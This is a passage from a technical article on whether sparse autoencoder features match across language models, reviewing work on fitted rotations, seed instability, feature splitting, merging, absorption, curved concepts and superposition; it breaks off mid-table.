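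Researchers can also compare two dictionaries without fitting a rotation by using a score that rotations don't change. Lan and colleagues used two such scores to compare SAEs from pairs of language models, mostly of different sizes or generations. They first paired features by activation correlation, then scored the directions of the paired features. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures the distances between the features in one dictionary and between their partners in the other, then checks whether the two sets of distances have similar rankings. *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best across the two sets.

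Middle layers were the most alike. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired features, and RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004. Groups of features with related meanings often scored well too. Emotion features in two sizes of Pythia had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Country features in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B scored only 0.39, against 0.17, and the difference was not statistically significant.

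The features that two models share often have a similar arrangement, so it is worth looking for a rotation between the models. But the scores cover only a selection of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no common keyword among their strongest examples, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This left between 10 and 30 percent of the pairs. They reasoned that some features have no real partner and that forcing them into pairs would lower the score. This is sensible for comparing how shared features are arranged, but it excludes the features that might not be shared.

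Lan and colleagues found that some parts of the feature spaces did not match, and they write that this could mean either that certain features are not universal or that SAEs are limited in capturing universal ones. A rotation-invariant score can't distinguish between these explanations, because it describes a whole set of pairs. The score also can't be inferred from activation correlation, since Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

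### Fitting the rotation

The most direct test is to estimate the rotation and undo it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for nine copies of Pythia-70m, which has a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained from different random seeds. McCann trained an SAE on the first copy and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others, scoring the result by *explained variance*:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

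Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The transferred SAE's average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. The scores were negative from the middle of the network onwards, so the SAE did worse there than guessing the average.

McCann then fitted a rotation for each pair of networks by solving the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*:

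$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\ \lVert A_N\,O - A_0\rVert_F$$

The matrices $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the activations of the first and the other network on the same text, with one row per token and the average subtracted. The fit finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimizes $\|A_N R - A_0\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The exact solution is $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_N^\top A_0$. The fit needs one batch of text and no retraining. Because $R$ preserves all lengths and angles, it can't produce agreement by stretching or squashing the space, as more flexible maps can.

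After this rotation, the same SAE explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variance in the other networks. The rotations were also large. The distance between a rotation $R$ and no rotation is $\lVert R-I\rVert_F=\sqrt{2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$. For a random rotation in many dimensions, the trace is close to zero, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2d}=\sqrt{1024}=32.00$. McCann measured an average of 31.99, which is what we should expect if the axes of one training run are unrelated to those of the next.

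The axes moved even within a single training run. An SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70m at step 3,000 of 143,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 on the final network and 0.73 after a fitted rotation. McCann tried only one layer of one copy and treats the result with caution. If it holds more widely, researchers also need an alignment step when comparing two stages of training.

Causal tests also require aligning the networks first. McCann built steering vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one copy and added them unchanged to the others. The vectors changed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the predictions of the copy they were built in. So if a researcher adds A's base64 direction to B without aligning the networks, a large effect is not evidence that B has the feature.

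### Recovered variance and recovered features

McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to a rotation. The explained variance seems to support this, but the activations of individual features agree much less. McCann ran the same SAE on the original activations and on those of another network, and correlated each feature's activations across the two. Depending on the layer, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Even after the rotation, only 15 to 51 percent of the features correlated above 0.5.

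A control in the same paper explains how both results can be true. McCann also studied a toy transformer, with 104,000 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream, that keeps track of nested brackets. Its SAE reconstructed random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy model's activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. The noise varies as much as the activations do in each direction, but it contains none of the model's features because it isn't computed from any input. The SAE has eight times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, so it can probably reconstruct almost any vector that varies in the usual directions.

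McCann uses this control to stress how badly the unrotated transfer fails, since even noise does better. But the control also limits what the successful transfer can show, because the toy networks reached 0.976 to 0.990 after rotation, barely above the range for noise. A rotation that aligns the directions of greatest variance could account for most of the recovery without aligning any particular feature. McCann reports no noise control for Pythia-70m.

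For the same reason, the tests McCann proposes for larger models are lenient. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the paper for the forum LessWrong, McCann writes that the rotation account would be false if rotation did not improve explained variance for some pair of large models. The account could pass this test even if one model lacked many of the other's features. McCann also defines two networks as having "the same feature" if some rotation matches their residual spaces. Under this definition, the networks share either every feature or none, so it can't be used to determine whether they share a particular feature such as base64.

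The low correlations after rotation do not show that features are missing, either. If the networks shared every feature, the 49 to 85 percent with correlations below 0.5 would all be shared features that the method failed to match. With a false match rate of 0.05, a failed match would then be 1.1 to 1.9 times as likely for an absent feature as for a shared one. Transferring an SAE may cause many of these misses, since a small alignment error can push a weakly active feature below its threshold. Separate SAEs on two copies of Pythia agreed better, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. These results are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues paired each feature with its best match, while McCann compared each feature with itself. Still, the gap suggests that a fitted rotation makes two networks look less alike than they are.

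### A match that a rotation should have destroyed

One of McCann's results conflicts with the rest. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy of Pythia-70m and compared their decoder directions without aligning them first. In the middle layers, at least 99 percent of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was between 0.91 and 0.93. If the networks' spaces differ by a random rotation, the best cosine should be below about 0.18.

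An SAE's decoder must write its reconstruction in the same coordinates its encoder reads from. If the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's, the directions that best reconstruct them rotate too. This contradicts McCann's explanation that the decoder directions agree across networks while the encoders read from rotated axes.

The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random directions and hardly moved, as Paulo and Belrose suspected had happened in Gemma Scope. McCann trained on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, whereas SAEs often train on hundreds of millions or more. McCann doesn't report how the SAEs were initialised, so this remains a guess. Giving each SAE a different seed would be an easy check. Agreement this close would be surprising even without a rotation, since Paulo and Belrose could match so few entries between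 two SAEs on the same network, though they used a stricter cutoff.

If the guess is right, almost all of the 99 percent are false matches that come from the SAEs' common starting point rather than the networks. Raw cosine also misses shared features between networks with unrelated axes. A useful comparison would start each SAE from its own seed, apply the fitted rotation to one dictionary's directions, and then compute the cosines. McCann does not report the result of such a comparison.

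### Different axes from one SAE to the next

Aligning the networks deals with only one of the two cases in the four-dimensional example. In the other, the SAE has learned different axes within the same space, which can happen even with two SAEs trained on the same network. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* studied this with 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. All were TopK SAEs with 64 active entries per token, trained on the same data in the same order, and they differed only in their initialisation.

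Few entries were close to the average reappearance rate of about three quarters. About half reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 percent. The paper calls the first group stable and the second unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8 percent of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The design of the SAE mattered more, which fits the table above. A TopK SAE can use any *k* entries without penalty, so with *k* = 4 it could describe base64 along B's four axes. Under a design that penalises total activation, that description would double the penalty. Accordingly, the share of unstable entries rose from 5 to 12 percent as *k* rose from 32 to 80, and was below 1 percent for SAEs with the penalty. But the SAEs with the penalty reconstructed the activations less well, with an explained variance of 0.83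 to 0.86, against 0.89 for TopK with *k* = 64.

The removal test showed that individual unstable entries matter little to the network. They were also active on fewer tokens, 0.18 percent on average compared with 0.44 percent for stable entries. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable entries, and "phrase" appeared in only 4 percent, compared with 32 percent. Base64 is a pattern in how text is spelled rather than in what it means, so A's base64 feature might well belong to the unstable group.

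Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared in other runs, but the region they occupied did. The main directions of one run's unstable entries captured another run's unstable entries nearly as well as their own. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable entries by their direction in one run did almost as well on other runs. The paper concludes that different runs often end up with different axes within the same region.

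Finding that A's unmatched base64 feature lies mostly in the region where B's unstable entries lie would be only slight evidence that B represents base64, because that region is large. The unstable entries effectively spread over 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500 of them. A fixed subspace of that size contains about 60 percent of the squared length of a random direction.

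A synthetic experiment isolates the mechanism better. It used 32-dimensional activation vectors, each the sum of eight features from a known set of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one two-dimensional plane. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. Dictionary entries for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. However, the subspaces those entries occupied were more alike across runs than expected by chance.

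All 20 features were present in the data, so the failure to match them was a miss. The researchers could recover some of them. They took examples with exactly one unstable entry active, added that entry's contribution back to what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and clustered the resulting vectors. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's own entries were. But the method relied on knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model. The researchers also caution that the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

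Some unstable entries may arise because there were no learned features to find. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few recurring entries across a wide range of cutoffs, so a recurring entry is good evidence of something the network learned. An entry that does not recur might reflect an arbitrary choice of axes for learned features, or an arbitrary description of activations that contain none. The researchers did not report whether the random network's unstable entries also share a region from run to run. If they do, a reproducible region is not evidence of learned features either.

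A researcher can test for different axes more directly by using Li and colleagues' method to predict the activation of A's base64 feature from a few of B's dictionary entries together. In the four-dimensional example, the four **b** entries would predict it exactly, although each alone has a correlation of only 0.5 with it.

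## One feature split, merged or absorbed

B may also need several entries to represent base64 because its dictionary divides text more finely than A's. Bricken and colleagues saw this within a single model, where one base64 entry in a small dictionary became three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

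An SAE *splits* a feature when several narrower entries cover what a single entry could. It *merges* a feature when one entry combines it with another property that often occurs with it. It *absorbs* a feature when a general entry fails to fire on some inputs where the feature is present, and a more specific entry fires instead and contributes what the general entry would have. In each case, network B may represent the property just as network A does, yet a search for a single matching entry can fail.

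### How splitting lowers the score

Suppose that A's base64 entry fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. B has four narrower entries, each of which fires on a different 250 of those tokens. If all activations have the same strength, the correlation between an entry that fires on a share *p* of tokens and one that fires on a share *q*, always within the first, is

$$r=\frac{q-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{q}{p}}$$

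With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.00025, each of B's entries has a correlation of 0.50 with A's. At a cutoff of 0.7, all five entries remain unmatched. At a cutoff of 0.4, one-to-one matching pairs A's entry with one of the four and reports the other three as unique to B. But the four activations add up to A's activation on every token, so their sum has a correlation of 1 with A's entry.

By the approximation on the right, a narrower entry passes a cutoff of 0.7 if it covers at least 49 percent of the broader entry's tokens. A feature that splits into two equal halves just passes, at 0.71, and one that splits 80 to 20 passes easily, at 0.89. Splitting hides a feature from this kind of search only when it produces at least three pieces and none covers about half of the tokens.

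A researcher can look for split features with a probe limited to a few dictionary entries. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letter of a word as the property. In one SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the feature "starts with L" had split into separate entries for lower-case l and upper-case L. A probe with both entries scored clearly better than a probe with either one alone. They counted a split whenever one more entry raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of the probe's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects.) A researcher could run the same test for base64 on B's dictionary, using generated strings and without needing any entry from A.

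### Larger dictionaries

The sparsity penalty causes features to split, and a larger dictionary allows more splitting. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the small dictionary's total activation is 2. The larger dictionary's combined entry has a unit-length direction halfway between them and an activation of √2, or 1.41. Both dictionaries produce the same vector, so the penalty favours the larger one, although it no longer has an entry for "blue". If the three shapes are equally common, A's "blue" entry would correlate at only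 0.58 with each of B's three entries for blue shapes.

To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsened it duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented, so that information was counted twice. Most entries whose highest cosine similarity with any entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 improved the reconstruction, and most of those above 0.7 worsened it.

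For the second kind, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of entries with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped whole groups of linked entries from one SAE to the other. Some groups contained one entry from the small dictionary and several from the large one, which is ordinary splitting. Others contained one entry from the large dictionary and several from the small one, like "blue square" with "blue" and "square". Matching by group captures both cases, which one-to-one matching misses.

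Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close relative among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. On tokens where this entry fired, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29, against 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. The average over all 657 entries showed a similar pattern. The smaller SAE had left out part of what the network represents, rather than dividing it differently, so no grouping of its entries would produce a match.

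Leask and colleagues also tested whether entries in a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones. They trained a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions of one SAE, and about four of its entries were active per direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The parts also closely resembled entries of an SAE with 3,072 entries that Leask and colleagues had trained directly on GPT-2.

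So if A's dictionary has an Einstein entry and B's is much smaller, the entry may lack a match only because of the difference in size. The combinations of simpler parts are far from exact, though, as the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

Layer depth may matter too. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) compared dictionaries of 2,048 and 8,192 entries on a six-layer transformer that writes chemical structures as text. The average best cosine similarity was above 0.92 in the early layers. Fewer entries were recovered in deeper layers, which Varadi and colleagues liken to broad concepts dividing into subtypes.

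### Small dictionaries merge features

Training a small dictionary doesn't solve the problem of splitting, because small dictionaries merge features instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this *feature hedging* and study it first in an SAE with a single dictionary entry. Their data have two features at right angles, **f₁** and **f₂**. Feature **f₁** is present on a quarter of inputs, and **f₂** is present only on a fifth of the inputs that contain **f₁**.

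We can work out the best single entry if the SAE uses the same unit direction **d** for reading and writing. Its expected reconstruction error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2-(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2\big],\qquad \mathbf{x}=\begin{cases}\mathbf{f}_1 & \text{with probability } 0.20\\ \mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2 & \text{with probability } 0.05\\ \mathbf{0} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

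An entry that points along **f₁** has an error of 0.050, because it misses **f₂** whenever **f₂** occurs. If we tilt the entry 13 degrees towards **f₂**, the error falls to its minimum of 0.038. The tilted entry has a cosine of 0.97 with **f₁** and 0.23 with **f₂**, so the second is about a quarter of the first. Chanin and colleagues found about the same ratio in a trained SAE. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the tilt doesn't make the entry fire on any additional inputs.

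With a cutoff of 0.7, a search would match A's **f₁** to this entry and report A's **f₂** as missing from B. If the two features instead occur together on 30 percent of inputs and **f₁** occurs alone on 10 percent, the same calculation gives cosines of 0.76 for **f₁** and 0.65 for **f₂**, so **f₁** narrowly passes and **f₂** narrowly fails.

A correlation between features is enough to merge them. When Chanin and colleagues let **f₂** also occur without **f₁**, but less often than with it, the single entry still mixed the two under a weak penalty and separated them under a strong one. When **f₂** was less common with **f₁** than without it, the entry gained a negative component of **f₂**, and a stronger penalty did not help. An SAE with two entries recovered both features in these cases.

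One test for merging in language models, where nobody knows the true features, is to train an SAE, add 64 entries and continue training. If the old entries had contained parts of the features that the new entries now represent, the old directions should lose those parts and shift along the new directions. In every SAE tested on Gemma-2-2B, at sizes from 128 to 65,536 entries, the old directions shifted more along the new directions than along random ones. The shift was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 entries or fewer.

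### Silent where it should fire

With enough entries for both features, an SAE trained on a general feature and a specific one tends towards absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty rewards it. Let **f₁** stand for "starts with S" and **f₂** for the word "short", so that **f₂** never occurs without **f₁**. Both directions have length one and are at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

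| | Reads along | Writes along | Activation on **f₁** alone | Activation on **f₁** + **f₂** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General entry | **f₁** − δ**f₂** | **f₁** | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Specific entry | **f₂** | **f₂** + δ**f₁** | 0 | 1 |

When both features are present, the reconstruction is (1 − δ)**f₁** + **f₂** + δ**f₁**, which equals **f₁** + **f₂** for every δ. But the total activation on these inputs is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general entry does not activate on "short". In the proof, the specific entry's direction can grow longer than one. Many SAEs keep its length at one, but the total still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

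Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with four features and four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the table.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One entry in an SAE on layer 3 detected tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not fire on "short", where an entry for variants of that word fired instead. The second entry's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general entry's, but the entry fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing this entry sharply lowered the model's score for the letter S when the prompt asked for the word's first letter. After the researchers took the S component out of the entry, removing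 the rest had no significant effect. So an entry that looks like a detector for one word also carried the information about its first letter.

How much absorption harms matching depends on the score. The general entry still writes along **f₁**, so its decoder cosine with A's entry stays at 1. Its encoder cosine falls to 0.71 after one full absorption and to 0.58 after two, so a rule that requires 0.7 for both cosines, like the one Paulo and Belrose used, would reject it after the second. Its activation correlation with an unabsorbed entry is roughly the square root of the share of tokens on which it still fires. If specific entries absorb 300 of the 1,000 base64 tokens, the correlation is 0.84 and the match still holds, but if they absorb 600, the correlation falls to 0.63. Absorption therefore makes a match fail outright only when it is extensive or the rule is strict.

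Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since they counted only cases in which the general entry did not activate at all and a single other entry clearly took its place.

The three processes respond to the design of the SAE as follows:

| | What B's dictionary has | Which training term drives it | When it is more common |
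|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several narrower entries | Sparsity | Larger, sparser dictionaries |
| Merging | One entry that mixes correlated features | Reconstruction error | Smaller dictionaries |
| Absorption | A general entry with gaps, and specific entries that fill them | Sparsity | Larger, sparser dictionaries |

No dictionary size avoids splitting, merging and absorption all at once. *Matryoshka* SAEs, whose first few dictionary entries must reconstruct the activations without the rest, were designed to prevent absorption. But Chanin and colleagues found that they merge features more, because those first few entries amount to a very small dictionary.

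### Curved concepts

The features discussed so far each have one direction, which a dictionary either contains or splits. Some properties vary continuously, and a network may represent them along a curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B while varying a day, a year, a temperature or a colour in a fixed sentence. The activations formed smooth shapes in a few dimensions, with similar values close together. Moving the activations along these shapes, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, also changed the model's predictions smoothly.

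A dictionary could represent such a curve compactly, using as many entries as the curve's space has dimensions, each available for every point. Or it could use local entries that each cover one stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. They trained SAEs of five designs, in several sizes and sparsities, on 500 million tokens, and none produced the compact solution. Reconstructing a shape took far more entries than it had dimensions, and many of those entries overlapped. Among the entries for years, some fired on a particular final digit, and so fired every ten years, while others represented the decade. The five designs also divided the days of the week differently.

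Two dictionaries can then differ even when both reconstruct the curve well. Suppose that A has an entry for 1980 to 1989 and that B's nearest entries cover 1975 to 1984 and 1985 to 1994. If the years are equally common, A's entry has a correlation of about 0.5 with each of B's. Adding B's two entries together raises the correlation to only 0.71, because the sum fires on twenty years instead of ten, so this helps less than it did for base64. Real entries rise and fall gradually, which would reduce the mismatch, but a shifted boundary is harder to correct than a split.

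Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between training runs, since different random starts may tile the same curve differently. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from differences between SAE designs. The explanation could be tested by training one design from several seeds and checking whether the unmatched entries lie on curves.

Finding the entries that make up a curve is also hard. Bhalla and colleagues tested which similarity scores correctly grouped three entries each for colours, days and temperatures. Decoder cosine and activation correlation both failed, but two scores based on which entries fire together did better. One of these was an *Ising model*, a statistical model from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of entries promotes or suppresses the other, after allowing for how often each fires. Entries for neighbouring parts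 of a curve may almost never fire together, so strong suppression can be a sign that two entries belong to the same concept. Grouping B's entries by cosine, as Leask and colleagues did, could miss these groups.

### Testing whether the pieces add up

One could explain any failed match by saying that B has probably split the feature. Li tested that explanation with the same removal test on DINOv2 and SigLIP that gave pass rates of 12 to 70 percent for single matches. A substitute passes if its effect differs from the original's by at most half the size of the original's effect. Its error is the square of the ratio between that difference and the original's effect, so it passes if its error is at most 0.25.

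Li ran the test in three settings, with five SAEs in each and 2,560 matched pairs. The first substitute was the single best match by direction. Li then tried two substitutes built from multiple entries of the second SAE. The *greedy* one used at most eight entries, added one at a time, each chosen to bring the total as close as possible to the original contribution. The other used *ridge regression* to fit a weighted sum of all the entries, with a small penalty on large weights. If the second SAE had simply split the feature, either of these should have reassembled it.

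| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single match passes | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Greedy sum passes | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Ridge regression passes | 345 (13%) | 1,104 (43%) | 1,852 (72%) |
| Weak matches | 2,048 | 1,222 | 544 |
| Weak matches that ridge regression rescues | 2 | 4 | 11 |

A weak match is one with an encoder or decoder cosine of 0.7 or less, which a typical cutoff would count as a failure. No weak match passed on its own in these settings. Ridge regression made at most 2 percent of them pass, and most of its small overall gain came from matches that were already strong. For between 86 and 95 percent of the weak matches, the greedy search selected nothing, because no entry in the second SAE reduced the error in approximating the original. If the feature had split cleanly into four, the first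 piece alone would have removed a quarter of that error.

This is strong evidence against clean splitting as the usual reason for failed matches between dictionaries of equal size. Both substitutes can add entries together but cannot divide one, so they would miss splits in which the first SAE has the narrow entry and the second has the broad one. However, the SAEs in each setting differ only in their seeds, so splits should occur equally often in both directions. Even if every rescued feature had split four ways, with four narrow entries that the test could not rescue for each broad one, clean splits would account for only about 0.5, 1.6 and 10 percent of the weak matches in the three settings.

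The result is less informative about the other explanations. If the narrow entries also have components of their own, as absorbing entries do, their sum includes those components. At the layer itself, ridge regression could stay within the limit only if the narrow directions had a cosine of at least 0.87 with the broad one, but the entry for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S". Shifted tiles would also exceed the limit. In the example with years, the best weighted sum of B's two entries leaves an error of 0.5, twice the limit.

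Li's SAEs were also less likely than some to split features, because splitting is more common in sparser dictionaries and the SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 averaged 552 active entries per token. Li compared dictionaries of equal size, whereas Leask and colleagues found their families of related entries across dictionaries of different sizes. A researcher who compares a small dictionary for B with a large one for A still has good reason to suspect splitting.

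A researcher who suspects that a particular feature has split has to test this by finding the pieces in B and showing that together they reproduce the feature on new text. A sum of many entries could fit by accident, so the test also needs a control. In Li's experiments, no substitute of any kind passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the added flexibility did not produce false matches there.

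If the pieces don't add up to the feature, a clean split can't explain the failed match, but this is still only weak evidence that B lacks the feature. Li's dictionaries, like those of Paulo and Belrose, described a single network, yet ridge regression failed for 87, 57 and 28 percent of the pairs even with all of the second SAE's entries available. If we treat these failures as misses, a failed search of this kind would multiply the odds that the feature is absent by at most 1.2, 1.8 and 3.6. With single matches, the limits are 1.1, 1.7 and 3.3. Allowing combinations hardly lowers the miss rate, so most of the misses must have other causes, such as features that one dictionary left out, different axes within a shared subspace, or entries that were never features of the network.

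## Features in superposition or spread over many units

A search over single units can find a counterpart only if the counterpart has a unit of its own. Network B may instead represent base64 through small contributions from many neurons, or in a part of its activations that the dictionary does not describe. B may also not represent base64 at all because it used its limited capacity for other features, in which case the search is correct to find no match.

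### A feature with no neuron

Suppose that a layer of B has 100 neurons and represents base64 along a direction with the same weight on each, **d** = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). This direction has length one, and its cosine with each neuron's axis is 0.1. When base64 is present with strength *a*, each neuron's activation rises by 0.1*a*, and a weighted sum of the neurons recovers *a* exactly:

$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{100}0.1\times0.1a=a$$

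Other features on the same neurons hide the base64 feature. If the layer represented only base64, every neuron would vary in proportion to it and correlate perfectly with A's feature. But the layer has room for 99 more directions at right angles to **d**, each with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 on every neuron. If all 100 features vary independently and equally, and we ignore any cutoff at zero, each neuron has a correlation of only 0.1 with base64. The weighted sum still has a correlation of 1, because the contributions of the other 99 features cancel. A search over single neurons would miss all 100 features. Removing neurons one at a time would not reveal them either, since each neuron carries only 1 percent of each feature's signal.

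With superposition, the layer has more than 100 features, so their directions can't all be at right angles and the sum is no longer exact. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1. One other active feature of strength *a* shifts the base64 reading by about 0.1*a*, and five of that strength shift it by about 0.22*a*. A threshold can filter out errors of this size, as long as few features are active at once.

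The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found in a small language model comes close to this example. Its direction has weights with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 of the 512 neurons, and the three largest of these are negative. The researchers found only one neuron with Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and it appeared in just one of the 20. The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English. A search over neurons would have suggested that the model has no feature for Arabic script, yet the SAE on the second copy of the model had a match with a correlation of 0.91.

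### Dedicated, shared or dropped

The standard account of when networks share dimensions between features dates from 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on invented data, so that they knew every feature in advance. The network compresses a list of *n* features into *m* dimensions and then tries to recover the list:

$$\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{x}'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad L=\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$$

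Each entry $x_i$ is one feature, which is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss weights errors on that feature by its importance $I_i$. Column *i* of *W* is the feature's direction, with a length near one if the network represents the feature and near zero if it doesn't.

With five features and two dimensions, the network kept more features when each was present less often. When all five were present on every input, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

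The smallest case has two features and only one dimension to represent them, and we can work it out by hand. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance *I*, and each is present in a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the other.

| What the network represents | *W* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 0) | *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4) |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | *p*/3 − *p*²/4 |
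| Both, in opposite directions | (1, −1) | (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 |

The network can only output the average value of a feature it has dropped, so its error on that feature is the feature's variance. If the two features point in opposite directions, ReLU removes the interference whenever only one is present, and errors arise only on the fraction *p*² of inputs that contain both. For *p* = 0.1, the best choice is to drop the second feature if its importance is below 0.057, let the two share the dimension if it is between 0.057 and 17.5, and give the second the whole dimension if it is above 17.5. If each feature is present on more than 57 percent of inputs, sharing is never the best choice. Elhage and colleagues made the same comparison and also trained networks across the whole range of importance and sparsity. In both cases, the outcome changed abruptly from one arrangement to another.

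A dropped feature is absent from **h** because its column of *W* is zero, so no probe, rotation or larger dictionary could find it there.

How much a network drops also depends on its width. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same toy model on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 present on each input. All the features were equally important and equally frequent. Narrow networks nevertheless split them into two groups, one with directions of normal length and one with directions of almost zero length. The first group always had more features than the network had dimensions, so a network can use superposition and still drop features. As the width grew, the second group shrank until every feature had a direction. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

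$$m^*\sim \bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features present. For these networks the formula gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

The features were all alike, so which ones a narrow network dropped could depend only on chance. Two copies with different random seeds would probably drop different features, so universality would really fail between networks with the same design and data. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, networks represented the frequent ones first and needed more width to represent every feature. If B is much narrower than A, we should expect it to lack A's rarest features first.

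Large language models may drop fewer features than the narrow toy networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) distinguishes weak superposition, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, from strong superposition, in which it represents many more and lets their directions overlap. It reports that language models are in strong superposition. That makes it less likely that B dropped base64 for lack of room, but it can't rule this out for a particular feature. Elhage and colleagues also said it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

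### Neurons and dictionary features in the same networks

Two studies compared networks that differed only in their random seed and got quite different impressions of how much the networks share.

| | Gurnee and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Five copies each of GPT2-medium and GPT2-small, with further tests on Pythia-160M | Two copies of a one-layer transformer |
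| Units | All neurons | 512 neurons, or 4,096 dictionary features, per copy |
| Measure | Share of neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 | Median correlation with the best match |
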